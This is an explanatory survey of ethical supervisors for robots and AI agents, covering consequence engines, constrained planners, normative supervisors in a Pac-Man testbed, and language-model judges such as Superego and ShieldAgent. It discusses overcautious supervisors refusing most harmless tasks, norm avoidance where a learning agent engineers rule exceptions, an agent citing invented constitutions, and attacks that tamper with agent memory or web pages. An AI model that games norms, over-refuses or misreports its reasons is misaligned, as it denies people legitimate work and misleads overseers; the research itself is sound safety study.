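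Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second person walking towards a second dangerous table, and the layer summed the two people's safety. The robot saved the slower person, who was further from danger, although the sensible plan was to stop the faster one first and then try to save the other. The researchers had not foreseen this result, which arose because the layer maximises the predicted result of a single action and cannot represent a plan of two rescues in sequence. They conclude that such software needs formal verification, which a separate layer makes easier.

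### Weighing a biscuit

Asimov's laws rank their concerns, but a care robot more often has to trade one against another. For the diabetic patient with normal glucose who still wants a biscuit after the robot's explanation, a supervisor that judged outcomes could compare three actions. All the probabilities here are invented:

| Action | Chance of a harmful rise in glucose | Chance of overriding the patient's choice |
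|---|---|---|
| Refuse and explain again | 2% | 100% |
| Ask a nurse to discuss it with the patient | 5% | 40% |
| Give the biscuit | 15% | 0% |

The refusal carries a small risk because the patient might find something worse to eat elsewhere. To combine the columns, the supervisor needs a weight $w$ for autonomy, and it picks the action with the lowest cost:

$$C(a) = P(\text{harm}) + w \cdot P(\text{override}).$$

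A weight of 0.1 means that overriding ten choices is as bad as causing one harmful rise in glucose. The costs at three different weights are:

| Action | $w = 0.02$ | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | **0.04** | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Ask a nurse | 0.058 | **0.09** | 0.25 |
| Give the biscuit | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.15** |

The supervisor refuses at any weight below 0.05, asks a nurse between 0.05 and 0.25, and gives the biscuit above 0.25. The patient, the request and the predictions are the same throughout, so whoever sets $w$ decides which action the supervisor takes. An error in the predictions can also change the action. If the true risk from the biscuit were 8% instead of 15%, giving it would be the best action at a weight of 0.1, rather than asking a nurse.

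A nurse would find it much harder to object to a weight of 0.1 in a settings file than to a written rule, unless someone publishes a table like the one above. Dennis and Fisher also doubt that a simulation could supply a figure like the 40%.

A monitor can use a threshold instead of a weight. Vanderelst and Winfield consider the Andersons' rule for a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. The robot accepts a refusal if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below set limits. They think their layer could apply this rule if a health worker or a database supplied the predicted benefit and harm. That is plausible, but the difficult prediction would then come from outside the robot, and someone would still have to choose the limits.

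Winfield describes a variation in which the robot calls out "danger!" to a stand-in for a person heading toward harm. If the stand-in replies that it has understood, the robot changes its model of that person from irresponsible to responsible and does not intervene. This lets an informed person decide without assigning a numerical value to autonomy, though it relies on the reply being true.

Even with good weights, the score covers only an action's consequences. If the nurse had promised the patient a biscuit that morning, the tables would be the same. In her comments on the e-puck work in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper accepted that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration. She distinguished this from the much stronger claim that it can choose the right action all things considered.

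### Prediction errors and the cost of looking ahead

The best measurements of a consequence engine come from a safety experiment with no ethical rule. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), an e-puck robot crosses a corridor where five others are wandering. Without the engine, another robot was within 22 centimetres of it for 25.2% of the time, on average over 54 runs. With the engine, this fell to 2.0%, but the crossing took 31.6 seconds instead of 19.6.

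These conditions were favourable because the simulated robots ran exactly the same code as the real ones and the tracking system measured positions very precisely. A hospital visitor's behaviour can't be simulated by copying code. People also predict what others will do, which the engine's straight-line model leaves out. When Winfield had two robots with consequence engines approach each other, each assuming the other would keep going straight, they sidestepped awkwardly in one run in five, like two pedestrians in a corridor.

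The engine also has to predict far enough ahead, but not too far. If it looks only a second or two ahead, the robot has no time to react, but if it looks too far, prediction errors grow and the robot finds no safe action, because almost every action eventually leads to some danger. The corridor robot adjusted its look-ahead between 7.5 and 15 seconds, extending it by half after a safe prediction and cutting it by a fifth after a dangerous one. A look-ahead this short would not detect that a biscuit undermines a diet, because a diet works over months.

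Computing time limits how many options the robot can simulate. The e-puck's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing produced 300 seconds of simulation, enough for 30 actions at ten seconds each. A plan for two rescues requires the robot to change its action once along the way, which gives $30 \times 30 = 900$ possible sequences. Simulating all of them in full would take 15 seconds, and by then both stand-ins would probably be in the hole. Faster computers help, but each further change of action multiplies the number of sequences by 30.

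### Learned world models

Programmers wrote the e-puck's model of its arena by hand, and the model could not respond to changes in the environment. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used *world models*, which learn from recorded data to predict what will follow an action. In robotics, the supervisor is often a "latent safety filter", which works on the world model's compressed internal (or "latent") representation of the camera images. *AnySafe* (2025) explains that one part of the filter estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable failure and another steers it away. *AnySafe* also lets a user show the robot an image of a situation to avoid, without retraining the filter.

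A learned model can miss a fact needed to judge whether an action is safe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that must lift a pan off a hotplate before the wax in it overheats, and compares a safety filter that has only colour video with one that also has infrared. If the model cannot distinguish a hot pan from a cool one, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) shows that the filter can then block the unsafe action only by also blocking the safe one, which is a false alarm.

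Predicting harmless results for unsafe actions is more dangerous than predicting harm from safe ones. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), this error makes the filter overconfident, so it intervenes late. The paper proposes comparing past predictions with actual outcomes, and assuming a worse outcome when recent errors have been large.

Other researchers have applied the idea to software agents that run on language models, where an early step that looks harmless can cause damage much later. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict the consequences of a computer-using agent's next step, and reports that this recognises long-term risks better than checking the current step alone. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that predicting ahead for each action takes a lot of computation.

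In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions help. They ran four language models as agents on office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks under three conditions: with no predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with a gate that sent risky actions back for revision.

The gate improved adherence to the safety rules for all four models on the digital workflows. GPT-5.6-Terra's score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, while its task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. On the household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose only for Gemini-3.7-Flash and fell by small to substantial amounts for the other three models. The gate used about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, on the digital workflows and three times as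 many on the household tasks. Optional advice had less effect, and agents that asked for a prediction on the workflows usually changed their action, but seldom to a safer one.

The predictions were part of the problem. Because most steps are harmless, a model could be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky ones. Its safety predictions also got worse further into the future, where a predictive supervisor is supposed to have its advantage. But when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so at least part of the benefit must have come from something other than the content of the forecast, perhaps simply from making the agent reconsider.

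## Supervising systems that plan or learn

A robot that pursues a goal over many steps can take only permitted steps and still reach a point where it has to break a rule. A supervisor that checks single actions won't detect the problem in time, because no rule forbids the early steps.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine from square A1 to the ward at A5, moving one square at a time:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
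|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Start | | | Private room | Ward |
| **B** | | Wall | Wall | Wall | |
| **C** | | | | | |

The robot must not enter the private room, and it must arrive within eight moves. The route along row A takes four moves but goes through the room. The route through row C avoids the room and takes exactly eight.

If the robot plans only for speed, it heads right. The supervisor permits the moves to A2 and A3, because neither breaks a rule, and blocks the third move, into A4. The robot has used two moves by then, and going back and around takes ten more, so it must either enter the room or deliver the medicine late. The first move had already made this unavoidable, since the shortest permitted route from A2 takes nine moves and only seven were left. A consequence engine could catch the mistake only by simulating whole routes instead of single moves.

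### Planning under a moral constraint

Researchers usually model such a task as a *Markov decision process*. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's square and the number of moves it has made. An *action* takes the robot from one state to another, and chance sometimes affects which state comes next. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, such as −1 for every move, and a *policy* $\pi$ specifies an action for every state. The value of a policy, $V^\pi$, is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. An ordinary planner looks for the policy with the highest value.

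The simplest way to add ethics is to subtract points when the robot enters the private room. Leaving the deadline aside, a penalty of three would be too small, because the robot would lose seven points in total on the shortcut and eight on the detour. A penalty of five would keep it out unless building work lengthened the detour to ten moves.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, reject this method. Small changes to the rewards can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour, and a single number mixes the task with ethics although the two have no common unit. Their planner keeps them apart:

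$$\text{maximise } V^\pi \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi).$$

A whole policy either satisfies the moral principle $\rho$ or violates it. On the hospital floor, $\rho$ could exclude every policy in which the robot enters the room or delivers the medicine late. The planner would then choose the detour before the robot moved. If the deadline were seven moves, no policy would satisfy $\rho$, and the engineers would learn this before the robot set off.

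Svegliato and colleagues encode three frameworks, each named after an ethical theory:

| Framework | What the developer supplies | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | A list of forbidden states | No chance of entering any of them |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, a penalty for neglecting each one, and a tolerance | The expected total penalty stays within the tolerance |
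| Virtue ethics | Recorded examples of good behaviour | Every action matches what an exemplar did in the same state |

The planner finds the best policy using the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, again giving later steps less weight. All three conditions are linear in these numbers, so standard linear programming can solve the problem.

The conditions are simpler than the frameworks' names suggest. The first framework is a list of prohibitions that does not depend on a deity. The last copies a good driver's actions but not the reasons for them. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that the encodings are simplified.

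The tolerance in the duties framework can also lead the best policy to violate a duty at random. Suppose that entering the private room carries a penalty of ten and the tolerance is three, again with no deadline. The best policy takes the shortcut with a probability of 30%, which gives an expected penalty of exactly three and cuts the average journey from 8 moves to 6.8. The patient in the room therefore loses her privacy on about three deliveries in ten, even though nothing distinguishes those deliveries from the others.

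Svegliato and colleagues measure what the constraint costs with the *price of morality*, the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best moral policy $\pi^*_\rho$ and the best policy without the constraint, $\pi^*$:

$$\psi = \max_s \left| V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \right|.$$

Avoiding the room adds four moves to the route from the robot's starting square. The worst case is square A3, where avoiding the room adds eight moves, because the ward is two moves away through the room and ten moves away without entering it.

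### Driving through a simulated city

The researchers tested the planner on three journeys in a simulated city. On each road, the car could drive at the speed limit, or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and there was a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. The table gives the price of morality for several settings, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained plan:

| Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
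|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Forbidden: speeding, and driving at the limit among many pedestrians | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Examples of cautious driving | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| The same, plus examples that avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

The longer list of forbidden states and the cautious examples reduce the car's performance by the same amount, because both leave it the same fastest choice on every road: the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and a lower speed in heavy traffic. So two frameworks named after rival ethical theories produced the same driving, and the developer's choice of what to forbid or demonstrate mattered more than the theory. With a tolerance of 9, the car behaved like the hospital robot with the shortcut. It sped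 with some probability on the first road of its route but drove more carefully on other roads with the same traffic.

In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics used two methods, in random order, to program the car to meet a set of moral requirements. The requirements were that the car never speed among many pedestrians and that it commit a lesser violation at most once per journey on average. All seven policies were optimal and met the requirements when the experts defined duties and a tolerance, but most were either too slow or broke the limit when the experts adjusted the rewards. Average development time was 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with rewards.

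The study had only seven participants, and its requirements suited the new method unusually well. "At most once on average" is already a penalty with a tolerance, so the experts had little to translate. The study shows that such a limit is hard to express through rewards, but a requirement such as "respect the passenger's dignity" would have been hard to express with either method.

The planner also needs a model that gives the probable results of every action. If the model omits wildlife on the road, a vehicle can follow a policy that satisfies the moral principle and still hit a deer. Many systems have no such model, because they learn their behaviour from experience.

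### The normative supervisor

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives rewards and learns a policy for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. The policy is often a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) add a supervisor to a program that has already learned its policy. At every step, the supervisor receives the current state and the possible actions, removes those that break a norm and returns the rest. The policy then picks the remaining action with the highest expected score.

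The supervisor represents norms in *defeasible deontic logic*. Deontic logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger reason can overturn a conclusion. To prove an obligation, the program must find a supporting rule whose conditions hold and show that every opposing rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if this is safe. Two further norms connect these terms to things the car can detect: turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. If the nearest cyclist is three metres away, the permission applies and defeats the prohibition, but at half a metre the turn is unsafe, so the permission doesn't apply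 and the prohibition stands.

The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player's character collects food pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander about. Normally the ghosts kill Pac-Man, but after he eats a special "power pellet" they become scared, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version of the game forbids this. Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5). The supervisor reaches its verdict in four steps:

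1. It records the two positions, and the fact that the ghost is scared, as logical statements.
2. It derives that moving north would put Pac-Man at (2,4), next to the ghost, which might step into the same square. Under the norms, such a move counts as eating the ghost.
3. A theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from a set of rules, combines this with the ban on eating ghosts and concludes that moving north is forbidden.
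4. The supervisor removes "north" from the list and passes on the other actions.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a supervisor in Pac-Man. In the first test, of 100 games, a policy that had learned to eat ghosts ate none under supervision. In a later test of 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 1,740 ghosts without the supervisor and 43 with it. He won about 91% of games either way, but his average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210 with the supervisor because he earned fewer points from ghosts. The supervisor's theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds per decision on average.

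The supervisor recorded the circumstances of each violation. Nearly all of them happened because Pac-Man was in a narrow passage with a scared ghost on either side, where every action, including standing still, counted as eating one. The researchers proved that the vegan game has only one other kind of position with no permitted action, a dead end with a ghost at its entrance.

When no action complies, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. It treats each action in turn as if it were obligatory and scores it by the number of norms that apply minus the number that the action defeats. The score ignores the seriousness of the norms, so an action that broke one grave norm could score higher than an action that broke two trivial ones.

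*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) deals with this by giving each norm a level of importance. Its supervisor uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions, and it avoids violations of the most important norms first. A parent whose child needs urgent help would therefore miss a dinner with a friend, no matter how many smaller promises that broke. In 1,000 vegan games, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts under this supervisor instead of 43, and the average running time was 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1. The difference in ghosts eaten could easily be chance, but the priorities are a real improvement.

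Some norms, which philosophers call *contrary-to-duty obligations*, apply only when another norm is violated. A standard example is that one must not murder, but a person who does must do it gently. Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 tests included a similar norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so standing still. With this norm in place, the supervisor recommended only "stop" in a recorded position where every action broke the "vegan" rule against eating ghosts.

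### Filtering actions or penalising them in training

Filtering doesn't teach the program anything. Neufeld's 2022 paper describes a self-driving car whose route crosses a private estate. A filter stops the car at the gate and it has to turn back, but a car that had learned about the estate would have chosen another road at the start.

Neufeld therefore also used the supervisor during training. Whenever the theorem prover shows that an action is forbidden, the program receives a penalty:

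$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if action } a \text{ is provably forbidden in state } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The program learns to predict its future penalties separately from its future score. It can then combine the two predictions in a weighted sum, or put compliance first and use the score only to choose between equally compliant actions. Because penalties are totaled separately from the score, the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are most compliant. Doubling every penalty doubles every policy's penalty total and leaves their order unchanged.

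Neufeld compared the methods in a small maze of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost, and in the full maze with two. The results for the version with weights, over 1,000 games each, were:

| Method | Small maze: games won | Small maze: ghosts eaten | Full maze: games won | Full maze: ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5% | 851 | 90.8% | 1,669 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 0 | 91.1% | 43 |
| Penalties only | 82.0% | 142 | 91.9% | 34 |
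| Both | 86.3% | 1 | 90.4% | 21 |

With the filter alone, Pac-Man committed no violations in the small maze but lost many games, because the supervisor kept blocking the strategy he had learned. With penalties alone, he learned a better strategy but still ate ghosts when he had an alternative. With both methods, he won most often and ate only one ghost, by accident, when they collided as he swallowed the power pellet.

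In the full maze, two ghosts could trap Pac-Man, and a filter can't help with that. Training with penalties taught him to avoid some traps. The difference between 43 and 34 ghosts is too small to mean much, but the drop to 21 with both methods is more convincing.

Putting compliance strictly first worked as well as the weighted version in the small maze but failed completely in the full maze. There, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position for the whole game because he could not break a norm from that spot.

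A filter also adapts to new norms at once, whereas a trained policy needs more training and may be unable to learn which actions the new norms permit. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts, the policy for the full maze did not reflect this permission, because its inputs counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. After Neufeld added the colour, Pac-Man ate blue ghosts freely, but he also ate 20 forbidden orange ones in 1,000 games.

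*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) presents the most recent version of the supervisor, which can filter actions, add penalties or do both. The supervisor also explains why it allowed one action and blocked others. The researchers demonstrate it on a simulated taxi driver with special duties in an emergency.

### Jiminy and Pinocchio

All these experiments start from a single agreed set of norms. The Jiminy architecture is a supervisor for cases where several parties, such as a device's user, its manufacturer and the police, each contribute norms and arguments. It builds a graph of which arguments attack which others and uses it to work out what the system may do. For instance, one party might argue against applying a speeding norm because a passenger needs a hospital, and another might counter that the road is icy.

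In the University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) raises several objections to Jiminy. Building and evaluating the graphs takes a lot of computation. The parties have to disclose arguments they might prefer to keep private. Jiminy also only selects actions before the system carries them out and doesn't adapt to their consequences, which can make the system short-sighted. The hospital robot could have consulted every patient's representative at A1 and still moved right.

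Alcaraz's own design, π-NoCCHIO, uses Jiminy's arguments to train a learning program. In each state, the advisers' arguments determine which norms apply. If the program breaks one, the design converts the violation into a numerical signal, and the program learns to avoid violations the way Pac-Man learned from penalties. The conversion comes from AJAR, an earlier framework in which judging programs scored behaviour against moral values. In AJAR, a good enough task result could make up for a poor ethical score. Alcaraz considers this acceptable for ethical compromises but wrong for norms, which are obligations.

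Another component of the pipeline learns the exceptions to known norms from records of behaviour, so that developers needn't write every exception by hand. Alcaraz tests the main design on a simulated taxi that must do its job while obeying norms such as a ban on speeding, and tracks its rewards and violations as it learns. The simulation can show whether the argument graphs and the learning program work together, but not whether real passengers, police and manufacturers would supply usable arguments.

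The thesis also identifies a problem it calls *norm avoidance*, in which a program exploits norms in a way their writers did not intend, for example by deliberately bringing about an exception. The rehabilitation robot's rules allow a snack between meals only if the patient's glucose is low. If the robot were rewarded for every snack it served, it could learn to schedule extra exercise until the patient's glucose fell, so that every snack complied with the rule.

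An experiment in Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests the same thing. One set of norms allowed Pac-Man to eat any number of ghosts once he had broken the vegan rule. He broke it 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers think the extra points led him into positions where he had to eat a ghost. This is plausible, but he also ate 43 ghosts under the ordinary vegan rule, and a rise from 43 to 55 violations could be chance.

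### When a violation becomes unavoidable

Alcaraz's complaint about short-sightedness applies to any supervisor that only removes forbidden actions. One remedy is to also forbid moves into situations where the agent may be unable to avoid a violation. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that an agent can sometimes comply only by preventing a situation from arising, and they tried this in the vegan game by banning the squares with power pellets. No ghost ever became scared, so Pac-Man never ate one, but he won only 13.9% of his games. His policy kept ranking moves onto the forbidden squares highest, and when stopping ranked second, he stood still until a ghost caught him. Banning whole regions around the pellets also put ordinary food out of reach, and he lost every game.

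Such bans require someone to recognise the traps in advance. On the hospital floor, the rule would be "do not enter A2 when carrying urgent medicine to the ward", which makes sense only to someone who has already worked out the route. An older technique called *shielding* finds the traps automatically by computing, before the system starts, which moves would lead it into unsafe states. But engineers must set the requirements beforehand, and the logic used in shields is poorly suited to norms about what to do after a violation.

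Svegliato and colleagues' planner avoids the hospital trap as long as its model is right. Training with penalties needs no model, but it offers no guarantee. In Neufeld's version, the penalty was also the same for every forbidden action, so the penalties did not steer a trapped program toward the lesser wrong. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique from safety research so that the program minimises its penalties for violations. Its case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations and obligations that depend on time, which would cover the medicine's deadline.

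Some violations are unavoidable whatever the design, because chance or other people can create dilemmas in which every option breaks a rule. Neufeld argues that these deserve different treatment from dilemmas that a system creates for itself. A driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital has broken the speed limit, but there is no reason to penalise her, since she did not cause the emergency. The hospital robot did cause its own dilemma, and penalising it for either option would teach it not to turn right at the start. Neufeld leaves open how a supervisor could tell the two kinds of case apart.

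## Language models that judge actions against written principles

A *language-model judge* is a language model that takes a written principle and a proposed action as input and outputs whether the action complies. Unlike the supervisors described so far, it doesn't need someone to turn the ethical framework into logic, scores or penalties first.

A nurse could write "do not embarrass patients in front of other people" and give that sentence directly to a language model acting as the judge. A formal rule would need a condition for every way of embarrassing someone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this point about words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context and which formal policy languages can't express. A language model can take context into account. For example, a patient may not mind if the robot announces her glucose reading while she is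 alone, but she may mind a great deal if her employer is visiting.

Written principles are also easy to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts models that are given a written policy with the usual safety classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. When the policy changes, engineers have to retrain the classifier. A model that receives the policy with each case can apply new wording immediately, even where few examples exist.

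The drawback is that nothing outside the model determines what a principle means. Anyone can read the nurse's sentence, but they can't predict from it which announcements the judge will block.

### The Superego agent

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor of this kind for software agents, named after Freud's term for the conscience. The user picks one or more "Creed Constitutions", written sets of principles for, say, a vegan diet, Jewish dietary law or material suitable for schoolchildren, and sets a level for each from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). The system adds a "universal ethical floor", a basic set of prohibitions that applies whatever the user picks.

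The governed system, which Watson and colleagues call the inner agent, then draws up a plan. Before the plan takes effect, a component called the compliance enforcer intercepts it, and the Superego compares it with the constitutions and their levels. The Superego can allow the plan, block it and tell the inner agent which principle the plan violates, or suggest an alternative. If the case is unclear or two constitutions conflict, it can pause and ask the user.

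Suppose an agent is ordering groceries for someone with a severe nut allergy, who has set an allergy constitution to 5 and a vegan constitution to 2. The Superego should block a pesto made with cashews. If the agent picks a dairy cheese, the Superego might only suggest a vegan one, because level 2 expresses a preference.

Watson and colleagues haven't settled how to resolve conflicts between constitutions. They are considering a penalty for each violation, equal to the constitution's weight times the severity of the breach, so that the system could accept a minor breach of a less important constitution. Using many constitutions at once causes another problem. When the researchers had the system plan a picnic with 28 constitutions loaded, the inner agent referred to only a few, and it justified its plan by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that nobody had written. A language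 model's explanation may cite a rule that the model didn't apply, whereas Arkin's governor, when it reports a failed constraint, names a rule that the program did apply.

### Testing the Superego

Watson and colleagues used two public test sets. HarmBench includes prompts that people wrote to trick language models into harmful answers, and a separate model classified each answer as harmful or not. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents, such as fraud and harassment, and harmless tasks for comparison. The baseline in each case was the same model without the Superego:

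| Measure | Governed model | Without Superego | With Superego |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 12% | about 2% |
| HarmBench: harmful answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| HarmBench: harmful answers | GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 100% |
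| AgentHarm: harmless tasks refused, first version | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5% | about 75% |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks refused, first version | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 2.3% | about 52.3% |

The Superego stopped nearly all the harmful tasks, but at first it also refused most of the harmless ones. Watson and colleagues then revised its instructions in plain language. They told it to judge whether an action was right, not whether the inner agent could do it, to assume that people with access to an account may use it, and to stop treating messages as spam just because they were automated. With Claude Sonnet 4, the revised version refused 2.27% of harmless tasks, the same as without the Superego, and 96.6% of harmful ones. The 100% in the table comes from a different version.

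This is good evidence that people can adjust such a supervisor by editing sentences. But the researchers wrote the new sentences after studying refusals on AgentHarm and measured the improvement on the same benchmark, so the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks could be higher. The assumption about accounts suits the benchmark, but it would be a poor principle in a hospital, where a visitor could pick up a patient's tablet.

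The benchmark's labels are also open to dispute. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 cases in which an intermediate version refused supposedly harmless tasks. They considered 11 refusals justified, three debatable and five false alarms. Those they considered justified included a refusal to download YouTube videos and repost them.

In all these tests, the Superego applied only the universal ethical floor. The results support its use as a general safety filter, but they don't show whether it follows a vegan constitution, treats level 2 differently from level 5, or asks for clarification at the right moments. Watson and colleagues describe plans for experiments on a nut allergy and on conflicting constitutions. They don't report how much delay the checks add.

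### Supplying the policy with each case

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of text, such as a user's message or a whole conversation, and return a classification with the reasoning behind it. The developer writes the policy and decides what to do with the classification.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to classify the text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so in 46.3% of cases and the smaller one in 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much bigger general model. One wrong classification fails the whole case, so a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score only 48%. On an older moderation test set, which OpenAI ran with its internal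 safety policies, both safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9%. This score combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its violation verdicts that are correct, so false alarms lower it, but it doesn't show how many there were.

OpenAI warns that the models can be slow and costly to run, though it doesn't give the delay in seconds. With a similar internal tool, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content needs the slower check, and sometimes lets the conversation continue while the check runs. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. A clinic with a new policy and no examples couldn't train such a classifier.

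Other designers let users choose between speed and reasoning. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a small model that accepts a custom policy and returns a safety label, with a list of violated categories if the user wants one. In its fast mode, the model gives the label immediately. In its reasoning mode, it first writes a short argument that applies the policy. The gain from reasoning seems modest. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason did 3–4% better on custom policies than models that don't, and suggests using the fast mode until the policy changes.

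### Turning a policy into checkable rules

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines a language model with formal rules to supervise agents that use websites. Before the supervisor runs, GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as company handbooks and translates them into temporal logic, which can express that something must always hold or must hold until something else happens. It splits vague rules into conditions that are plainly true or false, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the type of action they cover. Experts can then correct the result.

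When the agent proposes deleting a record, for example, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules about deletion. It searches the agent's history or uses other tools to determine whether each condition holds, then runs code to check the rules. It outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe, a list of violated rules and an explanation.

A violated rule doesn't automatically make an action unsafe. Each rule has a learned weight, and $S$ is the total weight of the rules satisfied by acting or by refraining. The probability assigned to acting is

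$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{act}}}}{e^{S_{\text{act}}}+e^{S_{\text{refrain}}}},$$

and the action counts as safe if $P(\text{act}) - P(\text{refrain})$ reaches a threshold that the user sets. Suppose a rule to follow the diet has a weight of 2 and a rule to grant requests has a weight of 0.5. Giving a diabetic patient a biscuit satisfies only the rule about requests, so its probability is 18% against 82% for refusing, and the verdict is unsafe at a threshold of zero. With four more rules of weight 0.5 in favour of giving it, the probability rises to 62% and the verdict becomes safe. Several minor rules can therefore outweigh an important one. Chen and colleagues accept this because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating them all as absolute could cause many false alarms.

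They compared ShieldAgent with GPT-4o under two simpler arrangements. The ranges cover two ways of provoking violations, by tampering with the agent's memory or with the web pages it visited:

| Supervisor | Accuracy | False alarms | Violated rules identified | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy at once | 73.3–75.8% | 6.6–7.6% | 31.5% | 6.3–6.7 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.6–82.0% | 15.0–18.1% | 69.0–75.0% | 75.3–80.1 |
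| ShieldAgent | 90.4–91.7% | 4.0–5.6% | 87.5–92.7% | 31.1–33.8 |

ShieldAgent had the best accuracy and the fewest false alarms, though its own developers built the test set. When it checked a working agent step by step on tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. Almost half of the completed tasks still broke the policy.

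A half-minute delay is acceptable before an agent deletes a customer's records but would be very awkward in a conversation with a patient. De Sanctis and colleagues' rule-based supervisor takes less than a tenth of a second.

*VeriGuard* (2025) uses a language model to translate a security policy into logical statements that a program can check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that translations by an unvalidated model are not guaranteed to be correct. If the model misread an "unless" in the policy, the program would enforce the wrong rule even if its own code had no errors.

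### One biscuit, two verdicts

Suppose the rehabilitation centre gives a language-model judge this principle: "Respect patients' choices about food, but do not help with anything that would seriously harm their health." At three in the afternoon, the diabetic patient with normal glucose hears the robot's explanation and still asks for a biscuit. A structured verdict could take either of these forms:

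| Field | If "harm" means an emergency | If "harm" includes setbacks to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Give the patient one biscuit | Give the patient one biscuit |
| Facts used | Glucose is normal; the patient has heard the explanation | The diet plan allows no snacks; this is the second request today |
| Reason | One biscuit won't cause a dangerous rise | Regular snacks would undermine the diet |
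| Verdict | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Intervention | Permit and record | Ask a nurse |

Both verdicts follow from the principle, and neither contains a factual error. They differ because "seriously harm" doesn't specify a period for measuring the harm. Staff could add that serious harm means a glucose level above the limit in the patient's care plan. The judge would then probably be more consistent, but someone would have to choose a cut-off, as with the written rules.

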